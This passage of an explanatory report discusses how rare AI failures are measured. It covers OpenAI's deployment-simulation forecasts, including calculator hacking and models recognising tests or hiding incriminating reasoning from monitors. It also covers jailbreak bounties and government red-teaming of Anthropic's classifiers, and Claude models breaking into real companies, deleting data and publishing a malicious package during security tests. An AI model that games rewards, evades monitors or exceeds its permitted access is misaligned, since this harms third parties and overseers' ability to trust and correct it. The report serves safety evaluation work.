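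That average depends mostly on common kinds of misbehaviour. Compared with a forecast of no change, simulation gained most on lying about tools, where it correctly predicted a threefold rise, and lost most on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Extremist content became about five times as common but is so rare that it barely affects the average, which is a weakness in a test of rare failures. Simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the other nine. A no-change forecast is hard to beat when rates change little, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be.

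The second hypothesis was that simulation would predict misbehaviour rates more accurately than Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's standard test, which uses real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The researchers converted scores on these prompts into predicted rates using a line fitted to three earlier models. Simulation was more accurate in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047. The researchers do not treat this as confirming the hypothesis, because they had corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the results. For the forecasts they filed before release, the p-value was 0.13.

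The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT replies, and the audit of real GPT-5.4 traffic found none. The threshold comes from the sample size. A behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% should occur about 20 times in 700,000 replies, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The researchers allowed for up to ten new kinds of behaviour at that rate, so the chance that any of them would occur fewer than ten times is at most 5%. They also assumed that the audit would catch any behaviour that occurred at least ten times.

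There is little evidence for that last assumption. Williams and colleagues found that the audit would have caught calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, but this is a single example of a fairly common behaviour. If the audit needed 100 cases instead of ten, the threshold would rise to about 0.018%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a related test of the company's monitor for coding agents. When OpenAI removed the description of one kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, the monitor still rated about 95% of the serious cases as at least moderately severe, but it rated fewer than half as severe enough for routine human review.

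Even with a perfect audit, a type of failure whose rate was just below the threshold would still occur nearly 30,000 times a day if there were a billion replies daily.

### How close the forecasts came

Simulation was much better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Across the three releases, the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in seven. For GPT-5.4 alone, Simulation was correct in all four cases and Challenging Prompts in two.

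Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses were on extremism. None of the models compared failed any of its extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Without extremism, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. So a good part of simulation's advantage came from a category in which the standard test no longer produced any failures to compare. For the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine, about what chance would give.

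Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, and any forecast that gets this broad ordering right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for forecasts made by simulation and 0.87 for forecasts that repeat GPT-5.2's rates.

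OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, which would be good enough for most purposes. But nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 missed by more than that, and all nine were too low, so a developer who relied on them would have expected less misbehaviour in those categories than occurred.

### A 21-fold miss

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses ChatGPT's web search tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn credit in training without doing what its developers wanted. Calculator hacking emerged with GPT-5.1 and was that model's most common misaligned behaviour in the study.

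The rate had fallen to 11 per 100,000 replies by GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted a further fall to 1.7, but the real rate rose to 35.2. In 700,000 replies, that is about 246 cases instead of 12. Sampling error explains only a little of the gap. The GPT-5.2 sample had about 200,000 conversations, so the forecast probably rested on about three simulated cases. The upper end of the 95% interval for three cases is 4.4 per 100,000, an eighth of the real rate.

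The obvious suspect is distribution shift. People use a new model differently, and perhaps they had started asking GPT-5.4 questions that involved more arithmetic. To test this kind of explanation, the researchers ran the simulation again after release, with GPT-5.4 regenerating replies in its own real conversations. That gave them three rates:

- A, the forecast: GPT-5.4 in the simulation, replying in GPT-5.2's conversations
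- B, the rerun: GPT-5.4 in the simulation, replying in GPT-5.4's conversations
- C, the real rate: GPT-5.4 in actual use

The total error is then the product of two parts:

C/A = (B/A) × (C/B)

B/A measures the effect of changed conversations, since the model and the test environment are the same in both. C/B measures the effect of differences between the simulated and real environments, since the model and the mix of conversations are the same. These effects can cancel out. If new conversations double a rate and a flaw in the test environment makes the simulated rate twice the real one, the forecast will be exactly right despite both errors.

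The environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfectly faithful environment, no GPT-5.4 forecast would have missed by more than a factor of about 2.5. On that estimate, the environment accounts for at least a factor of eight in the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies through different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed.

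"Distribution shift" is too vague a diagnosis to help with this miss, because it could mean either changed conversations or an unfaithful simulated environment. Collecting newer conversations would still have left the forecast far too low. A developer can check for an unfaithful environment before release by simulating the old model in its own conversations and comparing the simulated misbehaviour rate with the known one. The effect of changed conversations can only be measured after release, because nobody has talked to the new model before then.

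The forecasts also seem to depend less on the exact mix of conversations than one might expect. The researchers repeated them with 100,000 much older conversations, from 2023 and 2024, in the public WildChat collection, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This is encouraging for outside auditors, who can't see OpenAI's traffic. They usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, and without it the average WildChat error for misaligned behaviour was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, though that difference could be chance.

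But the GPT-5 models are closely related, and a major new tool could cause a much larger change in what people ask for. Misbehaviour rates also typically changed more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI updated the models' instructions. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period and now think using the most recent ones might have worked better.

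### When a model recognises a test

A model can make a test environment unfaithful by behaving better when it recognises a test. Barnett and Thiergart raised this possibility. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

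Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model read each conversation and judge whether it came from a test. They searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was in an alignment test. They also searched the chain of thought for metagaming, any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

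| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy judges it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The copy that judged the conversations relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of its false alarms in real use came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

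It is hard to say how far this distorts the measured rate. In tests for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of aims that the developers don't share, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a test in 26.8% of cases, while the separate copy recognised 99.99% of them as tests. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves as often as in real use. The measured rate is then too low by a factor of 1.4 if the model recognises only the tests it mentions, and by a factor of about 10,000 if it recognises every test that the separate copy could. The larger figure is an extreme, because the copy was asked directly and could read the whole conversation. But a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true factor could be higher than 1.4.

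GPT-5.2 showed about as little evaluation awareness in simulated conversations as in real ones, which is a strong point in the method's favour, but this may not hold for later models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so Astra may just mention tests more often than those models did. OpenAI also found metagaming about equally common in the simulation and in real use.

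In the same simulation, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times and by GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. The gap was similar when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed awareness of a test, so the test awareness that the models expressed doesn't explain it. But the monitor relies on the chain of thought, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there, so some of the apparent improvement could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

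Apollo Research, an outside group that also tested Astra, found that 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned, contained text suggesting it knew it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

### What the simulation leaves out

Because the simulation replaces only one reply per conversation, it can't show how a user would have responded to the new model or whether a small problem would have grown over the next ten messages. In early experiments, simulating several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts still covered the 20 categories, which the graders judge one reply at a time.

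The ChatGPT forecasts also exclude a large part of OpenAI's traffic. The sample leaves out ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, outside software that uses the models through OpenAI's programming interface, and sessions with Codex, the company's coding agent. It also omits temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who have not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Anyone who applies the forecasts to a company's customer-service bot assumes that the bot fails as often as ChatGPT does with ordinary users.

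Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but both rates can still be wrong, because missed cases and false alarms can distort them equally. OpenAI says that its grader for fabricated facts, the most common misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, has relatively low precision, meaning that a larger share of its flags are false alarms.

The most important limit for rare failures is sample size. OpenAI says that in these experiments the method could not measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million replies has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. To estimate its rate, a developer would have to extrapolate, or oversample risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling, as Williams and colleagues suggest.

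### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI now publishes such forecasts in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, estimated that 56 in every 100,000 of the model's replies would break the harassment policy before any other safeguards took effect. It also warned that the method was experimental and sometimes had significant biases.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how accurate its forecasts for GPT-5.5 were. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said the simulation had changed too much for a fair comparison between those forecasts and the model's real rates. The new card forecast a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the earlier figure for GPT-5.5, but found no significant difference in harassment when both models were simulated in the same way. Most of the drop presumably came from the change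 in measurement. OpenAI might have been able to check its forecasts if it had kept using the old graders alongside the new ones, and it says it will prioritise making such checks possible in future.

In the new card, OpenAI also forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that false claims of completed work would fall by about 30%. It found no calculator hacking in the simulation. The earlier miss is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of that result, although OpenAI now checks the environment before release. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise.

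Coding agents are harder to simulate because a single task can involve hundreds of commands that change files or contact live systems. Running an unreleased model on those systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model generate the response to each command, using a copy of the code, the original session and a database of past responses. With these resources, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, the rate was 11.6%. In the GPT-5.6 card, with a newer model as judge, it was 42%.

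OpenAI did check a forecast from this simulation, which was that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling monitoring, more often than GPT-5.5. When staff began using the model, OpenAI's monitoring found increases similar in size to those predicted. OpenAI cautions that these results come from use by its own employees and do not directly measure safety for outside customers.

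## Jailbreaks found after testing had found few or none

Unlike most of the people in OpenAI's forecasts, jailbreakers are trying to make a model misbehave. They may reword a request hundreds of times to get the model to produce what its safeguards should block. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a useful case because the company has published counts of participants, hours and successes for several versions of the safeguard.

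The classifiers are separate AI models that screen what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field such as chemical weapons. An amateur making such a weapon would need help with many steps, so one answer would be of limited use.

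### None in 4,720 hours, then one in a week

For the first bounty in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours and submitting 113 reports. None got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. However, the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

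Whether the bounty found nothing depends on what counts as a jailbreak. Nine reports contained half-detailed answers to more than six of the ten questions, but none contained more than five answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. The researchers think the best reports mostly exploited the grading, so the answers were less useful than their scores suggested. Another report appeared to show a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a software error that let participants see up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged an answer. It is reasonable to exclude this report when judging the classifier, but a real attacker would still have obtained the answers.

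The programmer Simon Willison objected at the time that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6^10, or 0.6%. But this assumes only one try per step. With two independent tries at each step, the chance rises to 17%, and with three, to 52%.

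Anthropic then built a version of its classifiers that refused far fewer harmless requests and tested it automatically. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's announcement, reports that 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. No single technique in the automated tests worked on all ten questions, and Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifiers would also stop universal jailbreaks.

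In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to jailbreak it through eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

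The universal jailbreak found in the public challenge does not contradict the bounty's result. If exposure is measured in hours, then by the rule of three, 4,720 hours without a success exclude only rates above about one per 1,570 hours. At that rate, the public challenge would have produced two or three universal jailbreaks, and it produced one.

The four complete passes are a little harder to attribute to chance. If they had been equally likely in any hour of either contest, the chance of all four occurring in the public challenge would be about 4%. But the contests differed in their questions and probably in the strength of the safeguard. Participants in the challenge could also use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, while those in the bounty could mostly resubmit only once.

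The timing suggests that people were learning as they went. All four passes came in the last two of the seven days, which would happen only about once in 150 times if the passes were independent and the effort evenly spread. Some delay was likely anyway, since participants had to clear eight levels and Anthropic announced the prizes on the third day.

### Fewer finds in later versions

Later bounties used a broader measure. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, count a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack gets answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions. The last column of the table shows how many attacks did so on all eight.

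| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Classifier that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The rate fell from one vulnerability in about 53,000 attempts on the original version to one in 198,000 on the production version. The improvement is plausible, but the counts are small. If the two versions were equally vulnerable per attempt, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities in the production version. The time spent finding jailbreaks doesn't settle the question either. The four universal jailbreaks of the original design took 27 hours each on average, and the one against its successor took 100. The single vulnerability in the production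 version took 30 hours to find, out of about 1,736 hours that participants spent on that version.

The zero for the two-stage version is misleading. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools, as Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote. The most dangerous attackers may have more skill, better tools or more time than the people who enter a bounty, which would be a distribution shift in the attackers.

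In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that also covered cybersecurity, and reported that an outside bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. By the rule of three, this rules out only rates above about one per 330 hours, a weaker result than the first bounty's.

The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended the model for everyone, trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and restored access on 1 July. It also found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 at that point.

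### The UK institute's record

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has had far more success than the bounties. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. This would be strong evidence even if the number of systems were modest. For example, breaking 20 out of 20 would rule out that more than about 15% of such systems could resist the institute's testers.

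The effort needed to jailbreak models has risen steeply in some areas. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's researcher Xander Davies (2025) described a 40-fold increase in the time its experts needed to jailbreak models for biological misuse, from 10 minutes for one model to 7 hours for another released six months later. But a single model's defences can vary widely between areas. One model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, which Davies attributed to companies concentrating their investment on a narrow set of dangers.

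The figures for 2026 mostly concern cybersecurity. According to The Decoder, a news site, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked those it received, and the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

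Fable 5 lasted somewhat longer. The trade publication SC Media reported that the institute had a jailbreak for single requests within a few hours and had extended it to malicious tasks with several steps after about two days. Anthropic called this progress towards a universal jailbreak.

These times can't be read as a single trend, because the tests covered different dangers and gave testers different access. For instance, Anthropic has let government testers see the classifiers' scores, which it says helps them find vulnerabilities faster, so an outsider might need much longer. But attackers' tools are improving. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If finding a jailbreak takes six hours both this year and next, the defences may have improved as fast as the attacks.

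The record also has a new gap because Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to the institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, described this as a first for the company.

### Sampling prompts and searching for them

One of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 harmful single requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Anthropic says the model complied with none of them. But the UK institute found a jailbreak within a few hours that worked for single requests about discovering and exploiting software flaws.

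A low failure rate in testing can be accurate even if attackers later find jailbreaks. A test on sampled prompts estimates the average chance of failure, while an attacker looks for the prompt with the highest chance. If one prompt in a million always works and the others never do, the average is one in a million, but an attacker who has found the right prompt succeeds every time. So evaluators can't use the average, even if it is measured perfectly, to put a useful limit on what a determined attacker can achieve.

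The attacker can also keep the prompt and share it, which can raise the overall failure rate. If 10,000 people learn the working prompt and each use it ten times in a day, they add 100,000 failures to the 1,000 that a billion randomly chosen queries would produce. The overall rate is then about a hundred times higher, even though the model hasn't changed. People do package jailbreaks for reuse. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reported on a commercial hacking tool built on jailbroken Claude models.

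Attackers can also succeed by trying many times, even if they don't share jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues tested a random sample of prompts from their first bounty, and the success rate for single answers was about 14% without classifiers and 0.5% with them. If attempts are independent, an attacker facing the classifiers has a 39% chance (1 − 0.995^100) of at least one success in 100 attempts, 92% in 500 and 99.3% in 1,000. Each success would produce a single answer; universal jailbreaks are much rarer.

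These figures are only a rough guide because attempts are rarely independent, and they can greatly overstate the risk. If the 0.5% means that one prompt in 200 always works and the rest never do, an attacker who keeps resending one randomly chosen prompt has only a 0.5% chance of success, even after 1,000 attempts.

Test results can also be far too optimistic, because attackers learn from failed attempts. A safe with a four-digit code takes about 5,000 guesses on average if you learn only whether the door opens. If each wheel clicks at the right digit, 40 guesses are enough. The automatic grader in the public challenge and the classifier scores given to government testers worked a little like those clicks. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), which covered 7,826 harmful requests, found that the classifiers and other defences blocked fixed disguises almost completely.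 Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's responses.

A developer can make jailbreak attempts riskier by investigating accounts that repeatedly trigger its classifiers. Anthropic did not do this during the public challenge, nor did it change the classifiers, so the challenge was easier than a real attack in those respects.

### Estimating how many kinds remain

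After a bounty, the developer knows which jailbreaks people found and wants to know how much they missed. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives an answer from the finds alone:

chance that the next find is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total finds

To see why, we can remove one jailbreak from the record and check whether any others of its kind remain. None will if that kind was seen only once. Repeating this for every jailbreak gives the share that would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest.

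Suppose a bounty produces 50 working jailbreaks of 15 kinds. Seven kinds turn up repeatedly, with 14, 9, 7, 5, 3, 2 and 2 finds, and eight turn up once. Dividing the eight kinds found once by the 50 finds gives an estimated 16% chance that the next find will be of a new kind. With so few finds, the usual 95% interval is wide, from about 3% to 29%. If all 50 finds had been of different kinds, the estimate would be 100%, meaning that the search had barely begun. The estimate does not measure how dangerous a new kind would be or how long it would take to find.

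The method assumes that the next find comes from the same process as the earlier ones, and adaptive attackers break that assumption. Suppose one of the eight jailbreaks found only once leaks and 50 people submit copies. There are now 100 finds and seven kinds found only once, so the estimate drops to 7%, although nobody has learned anything about the kinds still missing. A bounty that pays only for the first report of each kind makes the estimate too high, because participants have no reason to submit duplicates and nearly every kind appears once. Attackers who intend to use their best jailbreaks won't submit them.

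Patching most directly invalidates the estimate that 16% of further finds will be new kinds of jailbreak. If the developer blocks all 15 known kinds, the next find must be a new kind, whatever the estimate was. The 16% would still help measure what the patches achieve, because they should stop about 84% of finds by people who keep searching exactly as before. Skilled attackers, however, will look for jailbreaks that the patches don't block.

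The estimate also depends on how the developer sorts jailbreaks into kinds. If every wording counts as a separate kind, almost every jailbreak is new, but if all 50 are sorted into two broad families, none is new and the estimate falls to zero. Developers should therefore settle on the categories before the bounty begins, ideally so that one patch would deal with every jailbreak in a category.

### Patches, prices and recurring classes

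Anthropic says that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aims to make the remaining ones slow and difficult enough to detect before anyone can use them at scale. On this view, another jailbreak doesn't refute the approach. Developers patch it and judge progress by whether the next one is harder to find and less damaging.

Some of the evidence supports this. Hall (2026) reported in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 known jailbreaks collected by the bounty firm 0DIN worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because testing ended early when Fable 5 was suspended. The decline also mainly shows progress against old jailbreaks, as with the fixed attacks in the red-team study.

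Critics can point to the same 11, which worked on the day of release, before anyone had developed a new technique for the model. And if testers find universal jailbreaks in every round, as they did with GPT-5.6, patching the latest ones removes only the examples the developer knows about and does not make the system robust against the whole class.

Developers and hackers may also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic may have been right, but a claim of robustness means little if the developer can decide afterwards that each counterexample doesn't count.

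Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with its partners that scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, however reliably it works. This is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond but less suitable for judging a classifier, because a jailbreak with the lowest rating may still have gotten exactly what the developer trained the classifier to block past it.

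Both sides expect more jailbreaks, so finding another one hardly favours either, but they disagree about what happens after a patch. If developers are fixing whole classes of jailbreak, new ones should take longer to find, work on fewer tasks and differ from the old ones. If developers are only blocking individual examples, variants should appear soon after each patch and take about as much effort to find as before.

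An evaluator could test whether a patch made jailbreaks harder to find by giving the same team the same access before and after it. Suppose the team needed an average of six hours to find each jailbreak of a certain class before the patch, and finds three variants in 18 hours after it. If the team finds jailbreaks at a constant average rate, this result is about 67 times more probable if the patch made no difference than if it made the search ten times slower. Three jailbreaks would therefore be enough to reject a developer's claim of a tenfold slowdown, but only if the evaluator had recorded the hours spent searching.

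The published evidence is mixed. The 40-fold increase for biological misuse supports the developers' view, but the repeated discoveries in GPT-5.6, some within hours, support the critics' view, at least for cybersecurity.

The nonprofit FAR.AI has tried to measure the effort needed to jailbreak a model in dollars, so that people can compare companies. In July 2026 it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and estimated what an attacker using its toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

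This is a better measure than a count of successes, but the $14,000 overstates the cost for an expert. FAR.AI says that its headline figures assume a low-effort attacker, and that for some models expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by ten. The UK institute's two days on Fable 5 would come to $3,200, assuming 16 working hours at $200 an hour. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the institute tested the launch version, before Anthropic added its new classifier, and did not use FAR.AI's definition.

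The cost of finding a jailbreak also has to be paid only once. If 1,000 people share a jailbreak that cost $14,000 to find, the cost is $14 each. The defenders' case therefore depends on both how hard a jailbreak is to find and how quickly developers learn of it and block it. On 5 December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported one researcher's complaint that a jailbreak described in July still worked on the company's chatbots and that nobody there was answering. If that is right, attackers have had about five months to share the jailbreak and divide its cost among more people.

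## Anthropic's models breaking into real systems during security tests

In the first seven months of 2026, several Claude models broke into the computer systems of real organisations. Unlike in a jailbreak, nobody was trying to make the models misbehave. Testers had given them security exercises against fictional companies, but the models attacked real ones. Anthropic learned of the cases in its own tests only by reviewing old records, and within six weeks it had changed its mind about the cause.

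Anthropic's safety reports had described milder behaviour of the same kind. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer for users' credentials. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, caught Claude Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its tasks and the previous version in five, though it had not checked both in the same way. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, also criticised Anthropic for never giving even a rough idea of how much misbehaviour would count against its safety claims. The main rating was verbal, describing the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions as "very low but not negligible".

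In an assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release gave no warning of anything as severe as the break-ins. One training decision shows how insensitive the audits were. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, a restricted model, and only one practised on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot succeed. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and Anthropic chose it because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving out the practice tasks a mistake.

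### Three incidents, then a fourth

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents across six runs.

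All three incidents began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a closed network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do.

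- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the data on its assigned target and came across a real company with almost the same name. It attacked that company in four separate runs. In the most aggressive one, it copied users' data and deleted an account.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms checking new packages. One of them exposed credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the firm's live database.
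- An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the target and broke into an unrelated company, then stopped after recognising that the company was real.

Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Its July search had missed a set of runs with internet access, including this one, from January 2026, by an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 (a version saved during training). The model accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to abandon the task eight times in all, but a fault in the testing software kept the run going, and the model went on to break into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.

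Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

The failures began in January and were spread out over time, but they came to light in July and August because that was when Anthropic looked for them.

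### One failure, very different rates

The published figures for this behaviour range from vanishingly rare to almost routine:

| Record | Runs with the failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| July review | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| September search | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Simulated replication, Mythos 5 | 82% of 150 | 1 in 1.2 |

Between July and September, the number of known failures rose from six to seven while the apparent rate fell nearly 3,000-fold. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts, not because Claude had become safer. Most of those transcripts offered no opportunity for this failure, since only about 2% of the total showed signs of internet access. Anyone can make an overall rate look smaller by adding transcripts in which the failure could not occur.

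The 82% is a conditional rate, measured in simulated exercises that Anthropic built to recreate the conditions of the incidents, including a task whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Some of the difference arises because this definition covers more than break-ins.

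The overall failure rate can be tiny even when the failure rate under the triggering condition is high, because it also depends on how often that condition arises. If the condition arose in one run in 10 million and the model then failed 82% of the time, the overall rate would be about 1 in 12 million. But a customer whose work always involved the condition would see a failure in most runs.

Anthropic warns against taking the 82% as the rate in real use. An AI auditor adapted each scenario to try to draw out bad behaviour, so a fixed environment would probably produce a lower figure. Anthropic also doesn't know how often the conditions that trigger the behaviour arise in real use, so nobody can use the 82% to forecast how often it will happen there.

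Another problem with the simulations is that evaluation awareness may have made Mythos 5 look more dangerous than it is. In every run where the model caused severe harm, its reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. Evaluation awareness can also make a model look safer than it is, as with OpenAI's forecasts.

Comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the absolute rates, because all the models faced the same kind of auditor. Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Both rates are far below that of Mythos 5, but higher than those of the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which were 21% and 22%. If each model had 150 runs, the gaps with the two older models are only weak evidence that the newer ones are worse. But they are no evidence of improvement over the older two, which had both attacked real organisations, one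 as an early version and the other as the released version.

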